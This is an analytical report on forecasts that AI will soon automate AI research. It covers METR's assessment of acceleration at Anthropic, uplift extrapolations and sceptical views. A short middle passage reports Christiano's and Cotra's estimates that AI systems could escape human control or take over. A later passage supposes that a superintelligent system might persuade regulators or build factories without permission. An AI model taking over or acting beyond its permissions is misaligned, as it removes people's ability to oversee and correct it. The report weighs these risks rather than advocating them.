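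The research-taste method extends the recent improvement in models' research taste in a straight line to the level a superhuman researcher would need. It gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its inputs. The method leaves out any further speed-up from automation, so these dates should be too late if the recent trend is real, but they would be too early if the trend is a temporary burst.

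The automation method uses a graph from Anthropic that groups the company's research tasks by how much of the work AI does. According to Patel, the share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to more than 26 per cent in August. The remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over, in which case the curve would flatten before AI leads all of them. The graph also comes from a single company, so any errors Anthropic made in classifying its own work would affect the method's results.

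The method based on capability points uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Recently, each additional point has raised uplift by a larger percentage than the one before, and the forecasters assume this will continue. They get December 2027 if Anthropic employees' reports of past uplift are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, uplift has grown faster and the date moves to July.

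### A worked extrapolation

The uplift method is the easiest to reproduce. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to a worker's speed, so the part that AI contributes is uplift minus one. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that software engineers at the leading companies worked twice as fast with AI, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. Kokotajlo also estimated that an Automated Coder, the lowest milestone on the group's scale, would correspond to an uplift of 20. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the calculation runs as follows:

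- uplift minus one today: 2 − 1 = 1
- uplift minus one required: 20 − 1 = 19
- doublings needed: log₂ 19 = 4.25
- time needed: 4.25 × 5 = 21 months, or until May 2028

The Automated Coder's arrival date depends less on the starting uplift than on how fast uplift grows. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value for present uplift. That makes AI's contribution (uplift minus one) 25 times smaller than at an uplift of 2, but making up the difference takes fewer than five doublings, so the date moves only to the spring of 2030. If the contribution doubled only once a year, the Automated Coder would not arrive until November 2030, even from a starting uplift of 2.

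The doubling-time estimate relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters raised the estimate to about three and a half months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo raised it again, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

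Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always report uplift minus one as twice its true value, the estimated doubling time is still correct, because the error affects the first and last surveys equally. But if exaggeration grew as enthusiasm spread through the company, the estimate would be too short, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily rule that out.

### Filtering a model that was surprised

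The earliest date in the table comes from the AI Futures Model, the simulation the group has used since December 2025. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Half of those futures contain a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. In a typical one, models already have the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation then speeds up progress further. The forecasters got later dates when they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May, because a typical future that reaches 1.7 in November has been growing faster than that.

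Few of the simulated futures passed the filter. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues admit this and say they have no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

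A result that seemed so unlikely could mean that either the model or the measurement was bad. METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration, from all causes, of between 1.3 and 3. If the 4 per cent was a fair estimate, 40 of 1,000 such cases would contain a real speed-up. If a study like METR's would report such a speed-up 80 per cent of the time when it was real and 10 per cent of the time when it was not, there would be 32 correct reports from those 40 cases and 96 false ones from the other 960. Only 32 of the 128 reports, or 25 per cent, would be correct.

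These error rates are invented, and the forecasters have good reason to think the 4 per cent was too low, since several other signs also pointed to rapid progress. But if the model was wrong about 2026, its filtered version's forecast for 2027 is also doubtful. The simpler methods, which mostly give dates in the second half of 2027 or in 2028, deserve more weight, though they are not independent of each other, because several use the same staff surveys and internal records from Anthropic.

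### From 2027 to 2034 and back

The November post announces that the explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", a reference to the scenario that made the group famous. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how automated research could lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but many readers took the scenario as a firm prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 before publication, and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

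In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, while Kokotajlo spoke of "around 2030" with much uncertainty. Much of the delay came from the group expecting less help from AI in the period before it could do all the coding. METR's November 2026 report moved the forecasts so far because it concerned that same quantity.

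In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He also lowered the length of task an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80 per cent success, from three years of a person's work to one.

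By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland still gave a one in ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070. In November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, moved from about 2030 to 2027, as Mowshowitz noted in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Forecasters who change their dates in both directions are at least responding to evidence, but a median that moves three years in three months, largely because of one report, could move back just as quickly. The group's assessments of its own scenario have also been unstable. According to a passage quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts, the group had earlier estimated that uplift was only 17 per cent of the level that *AI 2027* predicted for that point. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since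 risen above the scenario's prediction. The November estimate puts AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, or at least one of those estimates was poor.

Mowshowitz had expected faster progress than many others did, and so revised those expectations less in November. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a serious possibility.

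### Predictions of superintelligence and of disaster

Paul Christiano's recent forecast has attracted particular attention because of his career. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible, and led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he made the forecast as a private citizen.

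In an interview that Patel published in November 2026 as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. The headline claim that AI able to overthrow the government could be twelve months away is consistent with this estimate, but a reader might miss that Christiano thinks a year will more likely than not pass without superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's reasons for changing his estimate, which included AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report. Christiano also said that progress had been much faster than expected even before this year's evidence.

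Christiano estimates the risk that people would lose control of such systems separately from the chance that they arrive soon. Someone could accept the one in three chance of superintelligence and expect it to be safe, or expect it in 2040 and think it would be catastrophic. The risk of losing control depends on how the systems behave and what precautions companies take. Christiano puts it nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent over the next year, and well above 10 per cent if developers go ahead at full speed. Over a longer period, Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe the chance of an AI takeover as something like a coin flip if companies build AI in the quickest and easiest way. Christiano calls all such figures subjective opinions, with no quantitative model behind them.

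Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, is often quoted alongside Christiano but made a weaker claim about dates. According to Mother Jones, Cotra wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" indicates that this estimate comes from extending a trend. Cotra's warning that the resulting systems could easily overpower humanity applies only if AI research goes through the feedback loop. Cotra has said that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

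Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, estimated that AI could match or exceed the best human experts in almost every field around the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Human Employment Will Go Away'*. Lin expected businesses to need time to replace workers even after such systems exist, and put the chance that AI eventually causes human extinction at 20 per cent.

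### What company leaders have said

The heads of the largest companies have mostly been vaguer. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also written that the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but he gave no date. Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, which has now passed.

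Anthropic has made the most definite official forecast. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that would equal or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. That period has now begun. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is work of that level in mathematics, but it does not show the same ability in most other fields.

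On 14 October 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI ...", short for recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that this would accelerate over the next twelve months. Neither man predicted superintelligence by a particular year. Both remarks appear in *2027*, by the pseudonymous blogger therandomarchivist.

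### Who gains from short forecasts

A company that seems close to building superintelligence finds it easier to raise money, hire researchers and get governments' attention. Pichai made the prediction on an earnings call, where executives are expected to be optimistic about their company's technology. Investors and the public have good reason to discount such statements.

But many people without shares in an AI company have moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, which would not help AI companies' sales. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) now thinks that transformative changes may come within months rather than years. METR, where Cotra works, takes no money from AI companies. Christiano has a closer connection as a member of OpenAI's board, but argues for slowing the work that OpenAI sells. Patel's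 podcast has advertised a product of Musk's AI company, according to the page for the Noam Brown interview, but Patel had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that models lacked basic abilities to learn.

Despite their financial independence, these forecasters are not independent sources. Many of them know each other well, and Cotra and Christiano are married. Mother Jones reports that one person who co-wrote METR's study received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies. Writers and nonprofits that warn of danger also gain attention, donations and influence when the danger seems near. The biggest problem is that several of these forecasters changed their minds after reading the same report. Anthropic had removed the most important data from it as commercially sensitive, and if that data is misleading,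 these forecasters are all wrong for the same reason.

Companies sometimes publish results that self-interest does not explain. In November OpenAI reported that, on a measure similar to METR's, its progress had sped up only slightly, which is an odd result to release if the company wanted to make superintelligence seem imminent. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer a sensible way to weigh what company researchers say. If nobody inside the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a strong reason to doubt it. Some do expect it, so their view must count as evidence in favour, but only weak evidence, since many of their coworkers expect it to take longer.

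## The case for a longer wait or slower effects

People who doubt that superintelligence will remake the world by about 2030 do so for two independent reasons. Some expect the technology itself to take longer. Others expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that companies, professions and governments will set the pace of change whatever the technology can do.

### Ege Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil traced most of the disagreement to the idea of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what its own models can generate. Better AI uses those resources so much more efficiently that recursive self-improvement continues through many factors of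 ten before it stops, and the company makes perhaps ten years' progress in six months.

Erdil thinks this could happen, but the evidence does not justify much confidence in it, in his view. In the conversation, he put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, which Patel summarised as about 20 per cent before 2029. Without such a loop, progress would still depend on how quickly companies can add chips and data.

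Erdil's two numbers are for different events, an intelligence explosion and full automation, but the first would presumably bring the second soon afterwards. If so, the chance of full automation rises by an average of almost ten percentage points a year until the end of 2028, when it reaches 20 per cent, and then by an average of 2.5 points a year for the next twelve years. On this reading, Erdil expects the next two years to resolve much of the uncertainty, and the wait will probably be long if the loop has not taken off by then.

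In the meantime, Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

In an interview that Patel published in April 2025, Erdil expected AGI in about three decades, or roughly 2055. His forecast has also moved, by about fifteen years in nineteen months, and AGI is now expected sooner, though the milestones may not match exactly. This shift is larger than the AI Futures Project's and is an equally good reason not to rely heavily on the latest forecast.

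The debate appeared three weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, which is the strongest challenge to Erdil's position. If AI already causes most of the acceleration at one company, the feedback loop has at least started. Erdil can accept this, because the loop may still fizzle out early. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that fully automating research would speed up progress a lot, and that the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than people do, would then "melt away". Nobody has yet observed a fully automated research company, so neither view has been tested.

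### Ramez Naam's argument against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made a fuller argument in September 2026, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* He agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

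A loop in which AI improves AI can sustain itself only if each improvement brings another at least as large. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a new model is 10 per cent better than the last one, and that using it for research brings a further improvement one fifth as large, or 2 per cent. That brings another 0.4 per cent, then 0.08, and so on. The whole series adds up to 12.5 per cent, so the loop adds only 2.5 percentage points to the initial gain before it fades. It would have to become five times stronger to sustain itself.

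Naam thinks the loop is weak because AI research has diminishing returns, with each improvement harder to find and requiring more computing power and money than the last, and that removing people from the process would not change this. He expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually but doubts that a runaway loop would follow without a major conceptual breakthrough. Kokotajlo and Patel treat the automation of AI research as the decisive event, so they disagree with Naam about its effects, not just its timing.

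Naam also doubts that automation is close. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI found that its models succeeded without human intervention only 86 per cent of the time. If a day's work consisted of 32 such tasks, each with an independent 86 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all without help would be 0.86³², or less than 1 per cent. Models can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so the true figure should be higher. But fully automated research would require them to work reliably for weeks or months. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks, but the company recorded none that AI completed entirely on its own.

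In November Naam added newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that AI can complete tasks about nine minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and Epoch AI's capability score are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. By his estimates, the figures in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long.

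Part of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist at an AI company might finish the same task in as little as a tenth of the time. Correcting for this would reduce the gap with the benchmark estimates to three- or fourfold. Even a hundredfold gap amounts to fewer than seven doublings. If task length doubled every four months, AI would close that gap in a little over two years, and the explosion would still happen, but later than forecast.

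The growth rate therefore matters more than the gap, and Naam reports that task length on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is the strongest evidence in the essay, though it covers only a few months at one company. Staff may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would make success at a given task length rise more slowly than ability.

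Patel's argument relies on running a vast number of copies of the best AI researcher. In October, Naam replied in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments so far, the gains from adding more agents shrink quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. A million mediocre researchers might therefore clear a backlog without finding the one idea the field needs. Naam admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like, and he compares the two sides' predictions at a billion agents only by extending the curves.

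Two proofs from 2026 test Naam's argument. Many people credit OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to a large swarm of agents, which suggests that using many agents can help with at least some very hard problems. The proof still largely fits his wider view, because in September he already expected "narrow superintelligence" wherever a machine can generate unlimited practice problems and check its own answers, as in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later was a success of this type.

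METR's report is harder for Naam to accommodate, because it found that AI progress had accelerated. In September, one of his main arguments was that it had not, according to the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Naam replies that part of the acceleration METR found was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by higher spending and other inputs. Their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports similar doubts from Séb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI, both speaking for themselves.

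METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025. Imas and Garicano consider a wider range of inputs, so their finding and METR's can both be right. Even so, Naam can no longer say there is no acceleration, only that its cause is uncertain. He has said he could be wrong.

### What present methods may lack

Another reason to expect a longer wait is that today's methods may lack something essential. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (Narayanan and Mitchell, 2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggests two candidates, episodic memory (a record of one's own experiences) and metacognition (an awareness of what one knows and how sure one should be). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes playing rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot. He lets it choose first, picks whatever beats its choice, and then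 asks why it lost every time. Almost no chatbot has given the correct explanation, which is that the players were taking turns.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called the problem very fundamental. A person who has learned to drive one car can adjust to another in a minute, but a system that generalises badly may need thousands of new examples. This is a serious handicap in any job where every case is different.

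Tim Genewein (2026) is more cautious in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay published for Google DeepMind on 19 November. According to the Russian-language report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Genewein lists weaknesses of current AI systems in learning continuously, modelling the world, making decisions and inventing fundamentally new concepts. Researchers have not agreed on whether developing current designs can fix these weaknesses or new designs will be needed.

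Genewein does not conclude that superintelligence is far away, and the essay supports uncertainty about the methods more than a late date. Genewein treats a new method as one of four possible routes, along with larger models, better coordination among many agents, and recursive self-improvement. Genewein also thinks that once AGI exists, running it faster and in greater numbers might be enough for some forms of superintelligence.

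The argument that superintelligence is far off because current systems lack some human ability assumes that superintelligence needs the ability, that current methods will not produce it, and that people or machines will take a long time to find a method that does. Mathematical results from 2026 have weakened the first assumption. Systems with all these recognised weaknesses have settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so a system can lack a human ability and still produce superhuman results in a particular field.

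It could still rule them out in others. In June 2025 Patel called continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, a "huge bottleneck". Patel's later forecast requires only that today's models be good enough at AI research to find out how to build models with this ability. The disagreement is therefore about the third step and whether AI research itself needs the missing abilities.

Erdil's prediction about video games would give some evidence on this. A model would be learning much as a person does if it could master an unfamiliar game in a few hours of play. Beating the game after millions of practice rounds would not close the gap with human learning.

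### AI as normal technology

The second view concerns what happens after AI becomes capable. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They objected to treating AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent being that acts on society from outside. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

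In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers not to adopt the thesis merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. The thesis would hold even if a much better model appeared, as long as people and organisations still needed time to make use of it.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people's views on two axes: how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics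 share that belief, so they concentrate on slowing AI itself. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want to preserve existing jobs and rules. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need for safety. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. Making discovery a hundred times faster cuts the total from twelve years to just over seven, and no further improvement in AI's ability to find drugs can bring it below seven. Halving the length of the trials as well would cut it to about three and a half. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the useful work starts with the obstacle, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations and rethinking how regulators operate.

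They have kept the central claim of 2025, that human and organisational change will set the pace. Calling AI "transformative" is consistent with the original essay, which used the same word for electricity and the internet. Their position has changed mainly in emphasis. They now state plainly that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they make the automation of AI research one of their main subjects. They also criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers or banning legal advice from AI.

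Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt the usual way of measuring it. Most tests use tasks that a machine can easily check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models, and a success would be evidence against their view.

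AI's rapid commercial growth has been the strongest challenge to their view. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes AI as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in human history. But a firm that buys AI subscriptions in an afternoon may still take years to change who signs off its accounts or how it trains junior staff. Rapid sales are therefore compatible with their view, although they leave institutions less time to adapt than electricity did.

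A more serious problem is that AI companies face few of these obstacles in their own research. A hospital cannot use a new drug without permission, but Anthropic can let an unreleased model run its experiments the day training ends. Slow change in hospitals and courts would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside such a company. Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument therefore gives good reason to expect slow effects from AI of roughly today's kind, but much less reason to expect a long wait for superintelligence. They need the separate claim that open-ended research is hard to automate to support a long wait.

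People who expect superintelligence by 2030 also reply that a sufficiently capable system might design a faster trial, persuade the regulator to accept it, or build its own factories without permission. Kapoor and colleagues consider this overconfident because it treats superintelligence as all-powerful, which makes any question about institutions pointless. The claim has not yet been tested, since no existing AI system comes close to running a drug company, let alone bypassing its regulator.

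### Doubts about direction and doubts about speed

Williams sorts these arguments by dividing the superintelligence view into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any human, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. A sceptic can dispute whether each change will happen or only how quickly. For example, a sceptic might doubt that AI can ever do research, or might accept that it will but expect the process to take decades.

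Erdil, Naam, and Kapoor and colleagues mainly doubt the predicted speed. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously, Erdil gives a date for full automation, and Kapoor and colleagues call the technology transformative. Mitchell and Sutskever come closer to doubting that AI is heading towards superintelligence, but their doubts apply only to current methods. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, sets aside older claims that models are only fancy autocomplete or that progress is about to stall. He thinks the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that superintelligence will come later, have more uneven abilities and change the world more gradually than those predicting it expect.

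One of those arguments is that extraordinary events are rare, so anyone who predicts the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. This is sound advice, but a low starting probability does not by itself justify a low final one. Suppose someone gives an imminent intelligence explosion a 2 per cent chance, then sees evidence that is ten times more likely if the explosion is near than if it is not. The odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17 per cent, which is within Erdil's range. The actual evidence may be weaker than that.

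General caution has also misled good forecasters about AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams contrasts this forecast with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. These are only two examples, and both concern what AI can do, so we can infer little from them about how fast the economy would respond.

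If the two sides disagree only about speed, the practical difference between them shrinks. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's September essay, is undecided about the explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. Speed still matters a great deal to a government that needs ten years to reform its welfare system, and to a company that needs to understand one model before it builds the next. But waiting until the dispute is settled is a poor plan. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even at Erdil's odds, society needs a workable plan for such a transformation.

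### Points in dispute

The length of the tasks AI completes inside the laboratories that build it is one of the clearer tests. If OpenAI's figure was 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach about 24 hours, or three working days, by the end of 2028. If it doubles once a year, it will reach a little over an hour. To reach a month of full-time work by then, it would have to double roughly every three months.

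Few of the people above have made dated predictions this specific, so most of the expectations below follow from their arguments. The column for the 2030 view describes its faster forecasts. Patel's later deadline, for example, would allow some of these events to come in 2029 or 2030.

| Point in dispute | The 2030 view, by the end of 2028 | A longer wait, by the end of 2028 | Slower effects, by the end of 2028 |
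|---|---|---|---|
| How much of AI research can AI do? | AI companies would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on people alone | AI completes tasks of hours or a few days, and people still set the direction | AI does most of the checkable work, but experts still reject much of its open-ended research |
| Does faster research feed on itself? | Years of progress take months, with little extra computing power | Each gain costs more computing power and money than the last | Uncertain; repeated tests of open-ended research give early warning |
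| Do present methods lack something essential? | Models learn new jobs from experience, perhaps by methods that AI discovered | Models still need far more data and practice than people do | Either answer is possible |
| Does capability set the pace of change? | Work and economic growth start to change soon after AI outperforms experts | Effects stay moderate because AI is still worse than experts at most jobs | Drug trials, professional rules and staffing change slowly even where AI outperforms experts |

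## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI is very probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which moved many forecasts towards 2027. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the increase. The evidence is fairly strong that progress has sped up but weaker that AI is the main cause, and people outside the company can check only part of the evidence for either claim.

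### How METR carried out the assessment

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to try the unreleased models. They therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how those models had performed. Anthropic let METR use Claude free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

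METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could then disclose that something was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. Mowshowitz notes that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The remaining benchmark results are therefore only part of the basis for METR's conclusions, and probably not the most important part.

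### The index and its uncertainty

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. A single test cannot track progress for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. The index instead combines many tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, both on the same scale. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a test is

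1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Software finds the values that best fit all the results together, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could include models that Anthropic never released because it dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

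The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. Points on the index have no natural size, so whether a rise from 150 to 155 is as large as a rise from 130 to 135 depends on assumptions about how hard the underlying tasks are. When METR changed those assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic would need about eleven months at the low end of that range, or four at the high end, to make what used to be a year's progress.

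Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Released models alone are weaker evidence of a lasting change in the trend. Mowshowitz argues that they could still be consistent with a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared and no other change. The later internal models make a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump.

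METR based its overall judgement of "around twice" on the removed evidence as well as the index. Most, but not all, of those who worked on the project agreed with it. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because improvements get harder to find and depend on growing computing power. The evaluators' conclusion carries some extra weight because the evidence changed their minds, though they could have misread it.

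### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

To apply METR's guess that AI's share is about 80 per cent to the index result, set the old pace at 1 and the new pace at 1.9. The increase is then 0.9, and the calculation is:

- AI's part of the increase: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- the old pace plus AI's part: 1 + 0.72 = 1.72, or about 1.7
- the old pace plus everything except AI's part: 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

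On these figures, the extra help from AI would by itself have raised Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its old pace, which already included some help from Claude. The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 documentation is a different number, since it covers all causes. Without the extra help, today's pace would fall from 1.9 to 1.18 times the old one, so Anthropic now moves about 1.6 times as fast as it would without that help. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4 and the same 80 per cent share, the effect of the extra help alone would fall from 1.72 to 1.32 times the old pace.

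The 80 per cent figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that training compute had begun to grow faster. Compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but steady growth does not explain a change of pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

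Progress has also accelerated this much before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, across all developers, began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged and developers focused more on reinforcement learning. At that time Claude could suggest code but engineers still had to copy and paste it, and the amount of code each Anthropic engineer produced had hardly changed since 2021. New ideas from people can therefore nearly double the pace of progress, which makes METR's 80 per cent figure hard to accept or reject without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

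One researcher interviewed, whose remarks Brinsa reports, said that programming an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI's help they now try many more. Most of the gain comes from this kind of assistance. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

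METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so this finding is among the hardest to check.

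### Acceleration and uplift

The claim that a company's models are improving 1.7 times as fast is much larger than the claim that its employees are 1.7 times as productive, because model improvement also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run.

For example, an experiment might take two days to program and five days to run. If AI made the programming twelve times faster, the experiment would take about 5.2 days instead of seven, a speedup of only 35 per cent. The researcher could prepare other experiments while waiting, but they would compete for the same chips, and the company would learn nothing from some of them.

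Economists often represent this with a formula in which progress equals labour raised to one power multiplied by computing power raised to another. If the two inputs matter equally, each power is one half. With computing power fixed, making progress 1.7 times as fast then requires about 2.9 (1.7²) times as much effective labour. If labour's power is only 0.3, it requires about six times as much. Multiplying effective labour by 1.7 when the powers are equal would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. The true powers are unknown, but the uplift to labour must exceed the acceleration in progress as long as progress depends on something that AI does not multiply.

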